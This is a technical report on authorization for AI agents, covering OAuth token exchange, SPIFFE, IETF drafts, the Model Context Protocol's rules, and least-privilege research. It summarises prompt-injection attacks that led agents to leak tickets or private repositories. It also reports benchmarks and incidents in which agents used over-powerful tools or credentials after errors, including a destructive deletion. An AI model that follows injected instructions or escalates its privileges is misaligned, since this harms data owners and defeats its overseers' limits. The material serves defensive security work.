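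If the invoice agent passes part of the job to a search agent, the new token names the search agent as the current actor and nests the invoice agent inside that field as an earlier one. RFC 8693 requires services to base their decisions on the subject and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors as information only. It doesn't require each new token to allow less than the last. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, agree that agents should not impersonate users, but they doubt that nested tokens can govern long chains, because a token's contents stay fixed once it is issued. They propose recording each delegation and its conditions in a central graph of permissions and consulting the graph at every request.

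### What the log reveals about Alice

A token that names Alice also reveals her use of an agent to every service that receives it. This hardly matters inside one company, but Flanagan (2026) argues in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that it could matter a good deal on the open web. Someone who sees a person visit several airlines' websites learns little about her. But she might ask an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, costs less than a certain amount and gets her to a job interview without her employer finding out. If the agent passes those instructions along to justify its requests, anyone who can connect the requests learns all of it.

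Flanagan points out that a service may be able to confirm an agent's authority without knowing who granted it. An airline, for example, needs to know that somebody will pay for the ticket and, eventually, who will travel, but it doesn't need the reason for the trip. Limiting what services learn conflicts with the wish for complete records, because details that help an investigator reconstruct an accident also help a data broker build a profile.

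### Which standard repairs which fault

Token exchange requires the agent to already have a trustworthy token of its own. If the agent gets that token by presenting a key from a settings file, the company still has a stored key to protect. SPIFFE, the open standard behind Google's agent identity, removes the need for that key. When a program starts, trusted software on the same machine checks it, for instance by looking at which container image it came from, and compares the result with a list of known programs. If the program matches, it receives a short-lived certificate or token in its own name, which the software renews automatically. Google's metadata service also avoids stored keys, but SPIFFE can work across different clouds and a company's own machines.

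This check identifies the program but not the state of the model inside it. An agent that has just read a prompt injection still passes, because the program's files haven't changed. It also isn't always clear what the name should refer to. Flanagan reports that a joint session at the IETF's November meeting discussed the difference between a program and one running instance of it. If a company runs a hundred copies of the invoice agent under one name, the log shows that an invoice agent acted for Alice but not which copy.

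The IETF's Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (WIMSE) working group deals with requests that leave the system that issued the identity. *Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture* (Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, 2026) defines a workload as "software executing for a specific purpose" and describes a design meant to carry the workload's identity and security context from one system to the next. Without a common format, the service that finally receives a request may be able to identify only the last program that forwarded it.

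Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) is designed to stop thieves from using stolen tokens. The agent creates a pair of cryptographic keys and keeps the private one. The token service records a fingerprint of the public key in the token. With every request, the agent signs a short statement of the operation, the address and the time, and the receiving service checks that the signature matches the fingerprint. Someone who copies the token from a log can't produce the signature. Such a token would have been useless to the PocketOS agent unless the private key had also been stored in a nearby file. As with Google's certificates, though, malicious code inside the agent can usually still use the token.

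Coarse scopes call for a different repair. A scope such as "refunds.write" would let the invoice agent refund any customer any amount. Rich Authorization Requests (RAR) let it ask for something more exact:

```
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "refund",
  "invoice": "1187",
  "max_amount": "40.00 GBP"
}]
```

Alice can now see what she is agreeing to, and the billing service can refuse a refund of £400. The service's developers have to define what a "refund" request may contain and write the code that enforces those limits. Someone also has to know the invoice and the amount before the agent asks.

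A limit can still get lost after the request enters the company. Suppose the billing service fetches scanned invoices from an archive that lets it read every file. The billing service's call to the archive doesn't show that the original request came from an agent or concerned only invoice 1187. Transaction tokens, which the IETF is still developing, are meant to fix this. When the request arrives, a token service issues a short-lived signed record of who made it and what it is for, and each internal service passes the record along. The archive can then refuse a request for invoice 1188, even if the billing service has a fault or an attacker controls it.

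### The drafts on agents

Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and it lapses after six months unless someone renews it. A working group may adopt a draft as a basis for its own work. Adoption makes the draft much more likely to become a standard but doesn't guarantee it. In *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, Flanagan (2026) tries to sort out the growing number of proposals for agents, two of which have the same name.

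| Draft | What it proposes | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Identity Management System (AIMS) | Combining existing standards for agents | WIMSE working group draft |
| Workload Authorization Grant | Tokens from outside services under an agent's own identity | Individual draft, updated 2 November |
| AAuth (Hardt) | An authorization protocol for agents | Individual draft, now feeding into work at the OpenID Foundation |
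| AAuth (Rosenberg and White) | An extension of OAuth | Individual draft |
| WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents | Independent identities and credentials for agents | Individual draft, February version due to expire on 1 September |

AIMS has gone furthest. It began as *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and Rosomakho, 2026), which aimed to apply widely used standards rather than define new protocols. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, written from the draft's side, explains this approach on the grounds that an agent is a workload like any other and that new proposals kept reinventing token formats and other things that already worked. In its view, a description of how to put the pieces together was missing. *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents* (Ni and Liu, 2026) also builds on WIMSE.

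The premise is right about identification, because a server can check an agent's certificate exactly as it checks a backup program's. It is less convincing about authorization, because an agent, unlike a backup program, chooses its actions. The OAuth working group seems to take that difference seriously. *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that the group held a series of meetings from September to examine whether its old assumptions still hold when software acts with less human involvement.

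*Workload Authorization Grant* (Campbell, 2026), whose five authors work at Anthropic, OpenAI, Okta, Defakto Security and Ping Identity, proposes a way to avoid setting up each agent separately at every outside service it uses. Administrators may have to do this at present, which encourages people to share one key among many agents. Under the proposal, the outside service's administrator decides once to trust the platform that hosts the agents. The platform then vouches for each agent under a permanent identifier, and the service applies its own policy to decide what the agent may do. Because new agents don't have to be set up at the service beforehand, a careless policy could admit a great many at once. The draft covers agents that work on their own behalf, not those that act for a user, so it might suit Priya's Monday summary but not Alice's request. Its authors call it exploratory and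 say it doesn't represent their employers' plans.

### A broker that distrusts the model

Whether these parts work together is an open question. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026), one of the few attempts to test this, assumes that an attacker completely controls what the model writes. A system passes the test only if the agent still can't exceed the authority delegated to it.

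They first simulated what they regard as common practice, in which the main agent holds one powerful bearer token, hands it to its sub-agents, and decides for itself what is allowed. All four attacks they tried succeeded: misleading an agent into misusing its authority, replaying a stolen token, escalating privileges through prompt injection, and taking over a sub-agent. They then looked for built-in limits on delegation in the default settings of three popular toolkits for building agents, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, and found none. They ran the scenario only on LangGraph, with a script in place of the model, and inspected the code of the other two.

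The proposed remedy is an authorization broker, a program of about 160 lines between the agents and their tools. Each agent has its own SPIFFE-style identity. When one agent delegates to another, the broker exchanges the first agent's token for one that covers only the subtask, expires soon and works only for the receiving agent. Every tool call goes through the broker, which checks the token without using the model and logs the chain of delegation.

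The broker blocked the four attacks and 11 others aimed at its own design, and it accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 randomly generated scenarios, a captured sub-agent could carry out all 8,100 actions in the simulated environment with the powerful bearer token, but only 1.5 on average with the broker. On a laptop, each check took about 2.6 microseconds and each exchange about 5.4, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to respond.

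These numbers are less impressive than they look. A correctly implemented signature should reject random forgeries every time. The researchers built an environment of size 8,100 and defined subtasks with an average size of 1.5, so the comparison mostly reflects their own design choices. Measuring on one laptop leaves out network delays. The researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, and they haven't released the test code. They say they have not yet run the broker with a live model.

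The more useful findings are that the parts can be combined in so little code and that the combination fails when an attacker can present the victim agent's identity along with its stolen token. In one test the attacker could do this, and the broker accepted the token. Dantuluri and Sundi treat this as a stated assumption of the design, so the protection is only as good as the check that identifies each program.

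### Valid access, wrong action

Dantuluri and Sundi list the confused deputy among the attacks they blocked, but their broker can block only misuse that falls outside the delegated task. Suppose the small shop on Supabase gives an agent the job of reading customers' tickets and adding replies. If Ben's ticket tells the agent to fetch the integration tokens, the broker refuses because that isn't part of the job. But the broker would allow the agent to follow an instruction in Ben's ticket to copy Ana's complaint into it, because this takes only the permissions to read tickets and add replies, which the job requires.

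Several readers made this objection in the comments on NIST's August post. One wrote, "Permissions control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission." Another observed that every identity may be known and every authorization valid while the work as a whole drifts away from what the user asked for. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, explains why organisations tolerate the same gap in people. An employee, who unlike an agent has a career to lose, may refrain from a permitted action because it would be unprofessional or could get them fired, and colleagues and supervisors are there to notice.

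The objection is sound, and the incidents support it. If Kiro had worked under its own identity with all the engineer's permissions, AWS would still have let it delete the environment. The only difference would have been a clearer log. But an organisation needs to distinguish the agent from the engineer before it can give the agent fewer permissions. NIST likewise presents identity as a foundation and asks for narrow permissions on top of it. A separate identity also lets an administrator shut off the agent without locking out the engineer.

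### How quickly can Alice take it back?

How fast that works depends on how services check tokens. Many tokens are self-contained, so the billing service verifies the signature and expiry time without contacting the token service. If Alice withdraws her permission at 09:10 and the agent's token expires at 10:00, the token keeps working for 50 minutes, during which an agent that makes one call per second could make 3,000 calls. With tokens that last five minutes, it could make at most 300.

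Shorter lifetimes mean more exchanges, and every agent stops when the token service is down. The billing service could instead check each token with the token service as it arrives. This makes revocation almost immediate, but it delays every request and still depends on the token service being up. The token service could also notify the other services when something changes. Shared Signals, which IDPro lists among the standards already in use, is designed for such notices, but each receiving service has to act on them.

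Delegation complicates this further because, under RFC 8693, exchanging a token creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one. Cancelling Alice's token therefore doesn't automatically cancel the tokens that agents obtained with it, and an organisation has to build that link itself. Dantuluri and Sundi's broker cancels every token further down the chain, which is feasible because all tool calls pass through one place. This would be much harder across several companies.

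An agent's authority may also change while one of its actions is waiting in a queue. In Shajari's example, the system approves and queues a trading agent's order, but new evidence leads it to lower the agent's trading limit before the order goes out. A program that treats everything in the queue as approved will place the order anyway. Shajari proposes numbering each version of the agent's authority and recording the number on every approval. If the system approved the order under version 41 and the current version is 42, the last checkpoint rejects the order before it reaches the market. Shajari has tested this only in a simulated trading system.

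Even immediate revocation depends on someone noticing a problem. At PocketOS, the volume was gone before anyone could have cancelled the token. The delay that Railway later added would have kept the data.

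## Connecting agents to tools: the authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common standard for connecting agents to tools, already has rules for how an agent's program gets a token, while NIST and the IETF are still working on identities for agents. Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024. By July 2026 developers were downloading its software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). The rules are strict about the token the agent's program presents to a tool server but much looser about the credential the server uses next.

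### Two places for a credential

Suppose Alice asks an assistant on her laptop what a supplier charged in March. The assistant contains an MCP client, which sends tool requests to an MCP server, a program that offers tools such as "find invoice" and "issue refund". The server then calls the company's billing system, which stores the invoices.

```
Alice's assistant  ----------->  MCP server  ----------->  billing system
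 (MCP client)     client's token          server's credential
```

The client needs a credential to use the server's tools, and the server needs one to access the billing system. Some MCP servers run on the user's computer, where the client starts them. Others run remotely and can receive requests from anyone who knows the address. MCP's authorization rules were written for remote servers.

### How the client gets its token

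Alice's assistant may never have contacted this server before, so it first has to find out where she can log in. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the client begins by calling the server without a token. The server refuses the request and points the client to a short description that names its authorization server, which logs users in and issues tokens. The refusal can also include the scope the request needs, such as "invoices.read".

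The client then identifies itself to the authorization server. If the two have no earlier relationship, the project now prefers that the client use a web address as its identifier. The client's developer publishes a document at that address with the program's name and the addresses to which the server may send the user after login.

Next, the client opens Alice's browser at the authorization server's login page. The request identifies the MCP server the client wants to use and includes a hash of a one-time secret. Alice logs in and approves the access. Her browser then passes a short-lived code back to the client. The client exchanges the code for an access token, sending the secret to prove that it started the login. Someone who intercepted the code couldn't use it without the secret.

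The token works only at the MCP server that the client named, a rule called audience restriction. The server must check that the authorization server issued the token for this server, and reject it otherwise. Suppose Alice also connects a currency converter whose operator keeps every token it receives. If her assistant used one general token everywhere, the operator could use it to access the billing tools and read the company's invoices. With audience restriction, the operator has only a token for the converter, which the billing tools would reject.

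Scopes limit what the token can do at that server. If the server doesn't state which scope it needs, the client asks for every scope on the server's published list. The project intends this list to contain only basic scopes, but if a developer lists every scope, the client will request them all.

The agent can also request more access as it works. If Alice wants a refund and the token covers only reading, the server rejects the request and returns the name of the missing scope, and the client can send her back to approve it. The new authorization request should include the scopes she granted earlier, so that the agent doesn't lose them. As a result, an agent that needed refund access once may well still have it days later.

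### Why the server may not forward Alice's token

The MCP server now has a token from Alice and needs an invoice from the billing system. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* forbids the server from forwarding her token, which would be the easiest solution, because this "token passthrough" can turn the server into a confused deputy.

Suppose the billing system accepts any token signed by the company's login system, as long as the request comes from a trusted program. A thief steals Alice's token for the canteen's ordering app. The billing system would refuse it from the thief's computer, so the thief sends it to the MCP server, which the billing system trusts. If the server forwards the token without checking it, the billing system may treat it as already checked and return the invoices. The billing system's log may also show the wrong source for the request, which makes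 the theft harder to investigate.

Some developers of company software object to the ban on token passthrough. Apollo GraphQL's *Limitations* describes an MCP server that checks the client's token and then forwards it by default, although customers can turn this off. Apollo says it does this because many companies' existing systems read the user's token to decide which records that user may see, and because MCP gives little guidance on how else to pass on the user's identity. Apollo admits that forwarding tokens can create a confused deputy. It advises customers to forward them only to systems meant to accept the same tokens, and plans to add token exchange or a separate login for those systems. A developer who blogs as peteski22 (2025) blames "dogmatic rejection of token passthrough" for keeping the project from considering other designs, including one that sixteen developers had supported.

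The objection has some merit. Apollo's server at least checks the token before forwarding it, so it should reject the canteen token, and the billing system can still identify Alice as the requester. Hardy wanted a request to carry the authority of whoever made it, and a forwarded token comes closer to that than the shared key that often replaces it.

### One key for every user

The Model Context Protocol's rules forbid a server from forwarding a user's token to the system behind it, but they don't specify which credential the server should use instead. Under the protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), the server "may act as an OAuth client" to that system, in which case it gets a separate token from the system's own authorization server. The developer can instead give the server one API key for that system and use it for every user.

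Such a server can follow every rule about Alice's token, which names the right server, expires soon and allows only reading. But the key the server uses for the billing system may work for years and cover every invoice and refund. The billing system receives the same key whether the request comes from Alice or from a temporary worker who shouldn't see any invoices, so only the MCP server's own code can tell them apart. If that code doesn't check, the server is much like Hardy's compiler, using its own licence for anyone who asks. Trend Micro's *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials* similarly warns that a key set on the server doesn't provide access control based on users' roles.

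In *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) examined how often servers fail to make this distinction. They traced the code of 6,137 MCP servers to see whether each sensitive operation required authorization from the caller, and ran some of the servers to confirm the results. In 46.4% of the 6,137, authorization was missing, or the server stored one approval and reused it for later requests regardless of who sent them. Reuse does little harm if only one person's program can reach the server, so the figure overstates how many servers are dangerous in practice. But the researchers found that people often share a server among several agents or applications.

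Token exchange would close the gap if the billing system supported it, because the server's new token would still name Alice.

The server can also ask each user to log in to the outside service, but this creates its own risk. Suppose the MCP server uses a single fixed identifier to connect to an accounting website. When Alice first connects, the website asks for her consent and leaves a cookie in her browser so that it needn't ask again. An attacker then registers a program with the MCP server and sends Alice a link that starts a login for that program. When she clicks it, the website recognises the cookie and the server's identifier, so it skips the consent request. The attacker receives the MCP server's login code, exchanges it for a token and can use Alice's accounts through the server.

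The website couldn't distinguish the attacker's program from Alice's assistant because both used the MCP server's identifier. MCP's rules therefore require the server to ask Alice to approve each new program before sending her to the website.

### Four revisions

The first version of MCP had no mandatory authentication for remote servers, and developers mainly used it to connect programs on one computer. The revision of 26 March 2025 added a "comprehensive authorization framework" based on OAuth 2.1, a draft update to OAuth (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Under these rules, an MCP server that relied on another company's login system had to act as a client of that system and also issue its own tokens to MCP clients, so in effect its developer had to build part of a login service, even for a simple tool.

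The revision of 18 June 2025 removed that burden. Parecki (2025), an OAuth specialist, explained that a separate authorization server would log users in and issue the tokens, leaving the MCP server to check them. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025), clients also had to name the server they wanted a token for, so that malicious servers couldn't obtain tokens that worked elsewhere. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025), new in that revision, already described token passthrough as "explicitly forbidden".

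The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025) lists the changes the project made on 25 November 2025. The project recommended the web-address identifiers for clients and let servers ask for additional scopes during a task. It also let servers send the user to a web page mid-task, where the user can log in to an outside service without giving the agent a password. This helps developers who want a separate credential for each user, but peteski22 argues that it doesn't address companies' main objections.

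The revision of 28 July 2026 mainly changed how clients and servers exchange messages, but it also added protections for clients that use more than one authorization server. A malicious authorization server might trick a client into handing over a login code that a legitimate server had issued. The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) now requires the client to check any issuer name in a login response against the name it recorded at the start. The client must also keep its credentials for each authorization server separate. The project deprecated dynamic registration, which lets a program sign itself up with an authorization server, although older systems can still use it.

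In *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, written for the foundation that now hosts MCP, Tabata (2026) notes that none of these authorization ideas is new to OAuth and that the changes mostly make existing trust relationships explicit. That description is fair for the relationships among the client, the MCP server and the authorization server, but the July changes still do not specify the credential for the billing system.

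### Optional rules and local servers

Authorization is optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), so a developer can build a valid MCP server without the login procedure. The protocol's developer guide "strongly" recommends authorization for servers that handle personal data or need a record of who did what. Remote servers that support authorization "should" follow the standard procedure, but they don't have to.

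The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol still says that a local server communicating with its client through standard input and output should not use the OAuth procedure and should "retrieve credentials from the environment" instead. The draft of the next revision contains the same instruction.

The environment here is a set of named values that a program receives when it starts. If Alice runs the billing tools on her laptop, she might put the billing system's key in the assistant's settings file, and the assistant would pass it to the server at launch. The exception makes some sense because the server already runs under Alice's account and only her client connects to it, so a browser login would add little security. But the key in the settings file is as exposed as the Railway token at PocketOS, and a coding agent that reads her files may find it. Using a remote server, such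 as the one Railway now recommends, can avoid leaving a key on the laptop.

The instruction allows temporary credentials. For example, another program could put a token that expires in ten minutes into the environment just before the server starts. But many developers seem to use long-lived keys.

### How many servers rely on static keys?

The answer depends on which of the two credentials one counts. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines the credentials that servers require from clients, while *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) examines those that servers use to access the services behind them.

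| | Zhou and colleagues | Skverer |
|---|---|---|
| Credential | Client's, for the MCP server | MCP server's, for the service behind it |
| Evidence | Replies from 7,973 live servers | Instructions in 5,205 GitHub repositories |
| Static key or token | 29% | 53% |
| OAuth | 30.45% | 8.5% |
| No credential | 40.55% | About 12% |
| Unclear | None | 26.4% |

The count by Zhou and colleagues is more reliable. They used FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for systems connected to the internet, and found 28,715 possible servers. They sent each one the opening message of an MCP connection and kept those that answered correctly. Two researchers checked 100 of these by hand and found one mistake. Among the servers they examined that required no credential, most were tests or demonstrations, but one let anybody query more than 5,000 internal records with customers' names, phone numbers and addresses.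 The method misses servers on private networks and on people's own computers.

Skverer, who works for the security company Astrix, had a language model read each repository's README, the file that explains how to install and use the software. The model couldn't classify the credential in about a quarter of cases. Of the servers it could classify, roughly six in seven used static keys or tokens. Skverer also reports that about 30% of the repositories did not contain a real MCP server, so the sample was probably nearer 3,600 servers than the 5,200 that Astrix advertises. A README shows what the developer told users to set up, and some users may do something safer. Astrix sells products that manage such credentials, and it released the study together with a free tool for storing them.

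Neither study shows how many servers use one key for all their users. Many of Skverer's servers run on one person's computer with that person's own key, which is risky but doesn't mix up two people's access. More encouragingly, 81 of the 119 OAuth servers that Zhou and colleagues could test fully also used OAuth with an outside service. But this was a small group whose developers had already adopted OAuth for clients, and the researchers still found at least one security flaw in every server.

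A later study, *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), found less use of OAuth. It tested 414 public servers in July 2026, and 91.8% had no OAuth. Padilla collected candidates from eleven sources, including code-sharing sites and MCP directories, and 41.6% of the servers confirmed in one round had disappeared about three days later. The sample therefore probably contains many short-lived experiments, and it doesn't show that OAuth became less common after the earlier count.

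### Enterprise-Managed Authorization

Asking each user for consent works poorly in a large company. AI Beat (2026) calculates that 500 engineers with twelve connections each would face 6,000 consent screens in total, and that the IT department would see none of them. The Agentic AI Foundation warns that people who get too many consent requests approve them blindly. Fisher and Galluzzo gave a similar warning about approval prompts.

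An optional extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization moves the authorization decision to the company's identity provider, the system employees use to log in to work applications. The project declared it stable on 18 June 2026. According to InfoQ's *AI Model Context Protocol Adds Centralised Auth for Enterprise* (2026), the aim is for employees to sign in once and then use every approved server without further setup.

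The extension uses a signed token called an Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, or ID-JAG. For Alice, it works like this:

1. An administrator approves the billing tools for the finance department.
2. Alice signs in to her assistant through the identity provider, as she does for email.
3. The assistant asks the identity provider for an ID-JAG for the billing tools. This is a form of token exchange. The identity provider checks the company's policy and, if Alice qualifies, signs the token.
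4. The assistant presents the ID-JAG to the authorization server for the billing tools. That server verifies the signature and returns an ordinary access token.
5. The assistant sends the access token to the MCP server, which checks the audience as usual.

A simplified ID-JAG might look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "company identity provider",
  "sub": "alice",
  "client_id": "assistant",
  "aud": "billing authorization server",
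  "resource": "billing MCP server",
  "scope": "invoices.read",
  "exp": "09:05"
}
```

The ID-JAG's audience is the authorization server, so the assistant can't open the invoices with the ID-JAG alone. It only confirms that the company allows Alice to use this assistant with these tools. The authorization server still decides whether to issue an access token and what the token permits.

The ID-JAG format is less settled than the word "stable" suggests, because MCP adopted it from a draft by the IETF's OAuth working group (OpenID Foundation, 2026). The extension works only where the identity provider, the assistant and the server all support it. WorkOS's *Inside the ID-JAG* (2026) reports that Okta was the first identity provider to support it, and that Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's code editor VS Code were among the first clients. It lists Atlassian, Figma, Slack and Supabase among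 the supported services.

The main benefit is central control. If Alice leaves the company, an administrator can disable her account in one place, and her assistant will get no more ID-JAGs. If she moves from finance to sales, her access can change with her department. An access token she already has may keep working until it expires, but nobody has to remove her from a dozen services one by one. The company also gets a single record of who may use which server, which would be hard to assemble from 6,000 separate consents.

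However, central approval doesn't narrow anyone's access. Once an administrator approves a server, "every authorized employee inherits access automatically", according to MCP.Directory's *MCP Enterprise-Managed Authorization, Explained (2026)*. If the finance department's policy includes refunds, Alice's assistant can get refund access even when she only wants to look up a price. A consent screen might have alerted her, if she had read it. The company can set a narrower policy, but the policy has to suit everyone in the department and all their tasks.

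A prompt injection can still misdirect an assistant whose access the company has approved. In the Supabase demonstration, central approval would have let the company choose which developers could connect an agent to the database, but the company would presumably have approved the developer who asked for the latest tickets.

The extension also covers only the client's access to the MCP server. The server may still use one key for the whole billing system, and the extension doesn't cover local servers. If Alice had put a billing key in a settings file on her laptop, disabling her account wouldn't cancel it. Someone would have to know that the key existed and revoke it separately.

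## Permissions for one task at a time, and keys the agent never sees

An agent can receive permissions for only its current request, rather than everything a department's policy allows, and lose them when it finishes. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, and some of their designs also keep the underlying keys from the agent.

### Summarising one repository's issues

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant connected to the code-hosting site GitHub through its MCP server. The user connects it with a classic personal access token that has the "repo" scope. The assistant can then use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository (a project's files and their history) that the user can access. To summarize the open issues (unresolved bug reports and requests) in one repository, the assistant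 needs two read-only tools in that repository.

Suppose the user can access 50 repositories and every tool works in each of them. Counting one tool in one repository as one permission gives a rough idea of the excess:

| Access | Tools | Repositories | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic token with the repo scope | 40 | 50 | 2,000 |
| Without the tools that write | 24 | 50 | 1,200 |
| In one repository only | 24 | 1 | 24 |
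| Only the tools the task needs | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Removing the write tools would stop the agent from changing any code, but it could still read every private repository. In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs described how an instruction planted in a public repository could lead an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. GitHub offers fine-grained tokens, and one limited to reading the public repository would have prevented this.

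The user's next request might be to fix a failing build, which requires write access, and the one after that might involve another repository. Creating a new token for each request is tedious, so people create one that covers everything. The agent could instead ask the user to approve each extension of its access, but users may approve these requests without much scrutiny. Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts.

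Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose letting an agent's permissions expand temporarily and then shrink back. The owner sets a small permanent baseline and an outer limit. Between the two, the agent can borrow permissions by the minute, at a price that it sees in advance and pays from a slowly refilling budget. In their example, an agent fixing a build first borrows read access at 1.5 points a minute. Six minutes later, once it knows what is wrong, it adds write access, which raises the price to 14 points a minute, and it returns both after six more minutes. The repair costs 6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 points. Borrowing both for 20 minutes at the outset would have cost 240.

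The prices are illustrative and the agent's behaviour is simulated, so the example explains the accounting but doesn't show that a real agent would economise. In a second simulated task, a hidden instruction makes the agent collect private code. The budget lets it borrow eight private repositories. It can't publish them, because a separate fixed rule forbids any session from combining untrusted text, private data and a way to send data out. The rule therefore prevents the leak, while the budget only limits how much the agent can read. The rule would also block a developer who had a good reason to move private code into a public project, unless the owner made an exception.

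### Which tool an agent picks

An agent may use a more powerful tool even when it has a narrow one. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) built a test called ToolPrivBench and found that 6 of 11 agents did this in more than 30% of 544 scenarios. The elastic-privilege proposal cites this finding.

Each scenario gives the agent a task and six tools, three narrow and three powerful, any of which can complete the task alone. In one scenario, the agent has to record that an employee has a new manager. The narrow tools use the normal personnel system, with its checks and notifications. One of the powerful tools writes directly to the employee database, and another changes every company directory with master credentials. Two language models checked that every tool was sufficient, and human reviewers then discarded unclear cases. The tools are simulated.

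The narrow tools fail at first with a temporary error unrelated to permissions, such as a server down for maintenance. The agent has five turns. Yang and colleagues count a case against the agent if it uses a powerful tool before trying all the narrow ones.

The rates ranged from 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download. Most of the failures came after the errors. GPT-5.2 went wrong in 53 scenarios. It chose a powerful tool first in five of them, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. The PocketOS agent and some of the small agents that Kaya and colleagues tested also switched to stronger credentials after something failed.

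Every narrow tool in the test fails on its first call, so the headline figure shouldn't be read as a rate for everyday work. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran all 544 scenarios on eight models in October. They also switched the errors off for the three smallest models. One of these, Qwen3-8B, then used a powerful tool in 8.1% of scenarios, down from 70.4% with the errors on.

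In another respect, the figure understates how often agents use powerful tools unnecessarily. It doesn't count an agent as failing if it tries each narrow tool once before turning to a powerful one, even though a second attempt at any narrow tool would have succeeded. Kimi K2.5 used a powerful tool too early in 18.0% of the rerun's scenarios but used one at some point in 87.3%.

The rerun mainly tested whether it helps to tell the agent how powerful each tool is. The researchers added a short label to every tool's description, such as "administer, cost 9/10". In another condition they instructed the agent to prefer minimal permissions and to retry at the same level after an error. The results for Qwen3.5-397B, one of the larger models, show the pattern:

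| Condition | Powerful tool used too early | Powerful tool used at any point | Task finished without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

With labels alone, this model mostly tried all the narrow tools before using a powerful one anyway. The instruction helped more, probably because it told the agent to retry. Irrelevant labels giving the tool's typical response time didn't reduce the problem on any model, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the effect.

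Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't reliably help. When Yang and colleagues tried one such method on two small models, the rate fell from 68.8% to 62.5% on one and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% on the other. Training aimed directly at the habit worked better and lowered the rate to 27.0% on Qwen3-8B.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had low rates partly because it gave up. In the rerun it finished only 19.9% of the tasks without any help, and it usually tried each narrow tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. Many owners of a production database would prefer that it stop. Newer models may do better on both counts. But even with labels and instructions, Qwen3.5-397B used a needlessly powerful tool in four out of ten scenarios, so an organisation that wants to rule this out has to withhold the tool.

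### A classifier that reads the task

Somebody or something has to decide which tools each task needs before the rest can be withheld. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) tested whether a small language model can make that decision. Companies give employees permissions by role because nobody could adjust a person's access for every task, but Noyan points out that an agent's task arrives as text that a program can read in a fraction of a second.

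The agent has no say in Noyan's design. It receives a permission only if three separate checks agree:

1. The employee's department is allowed to have it.
2. A classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories, predicts from the task description that the task needs it.
3. It doesn't form a forbidden combination with another permission, under rules that Noyan wrote from the company's policy.

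The company is fictional and has six departments and 15 kinds of permission, such as reading the database or sending email to outsiders. A language model generated 600 task descriptions and labelled each with the permissions it requires. An independent expert's labels closely matched the model's. Noyan trained the classifier on 500 of the descriptions and tested it on the other 100.

Noyan gave each of the 15 permissions one to three points according to its risk, for a total of 31. Limiting agents to their department's permissions lowered the average per task to 22.35 points, 27.9% below that total. Adding the classifier and the rules lowered it to 4.85, or 84.4% below the total.

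Noyan ran no attacks, and all 600 tasks are legitimate. The 84.4% therefore measures permissions that a misled agent wouldn't have, not the share of attacks the system would stop. It also counts permissions that the system removed by mistake, so a system that removed every permission would score 100% even though no agent could do any work.

That makes the disruption to legitimate work as important as the main result. In 23 of the 100 test tasks, the agent lost at least one permission it needed, so it would have had to ask for more or fail. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should withhold needed permissions in fewer than 10% of tasks and also meet a standard for precision, but none of the settings met both criteria. Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial model given six examples, withheld needed permissions in only 11% of tasks at its standard setting, but it also granted more permissions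 that the tasks didn't need.

The rules against combining certain permissions removed nothing that the classifier hadn't already removed. Noyan then tested them without the classifier, as if an attacker had got past it. One rule takes away web requests from any agent that can also read the database, because the two together could leak records. It exempts the data and analytics department, whose work sometimes requires both. In the security department, the rule cut the risk points by 11.5% but blocked 20 of 90 legitimate tasks. Nineteen of those tasks needed web access but not the database, and failed because the department's role allowed both. Noyan concludes that software should apply such rules while the agent works, and refuse the second permission only once the agent has used the first.

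A single permission, database_read, accounted for 34% of the remaining unneeded risk points. It covers both a list of office addresses and a table of salaries. A better classifier can't separate the two if the same permission applies to both, so Noyan wants to split the permission before improving the model.

### MiniScope, PAuth and AgenTRIM

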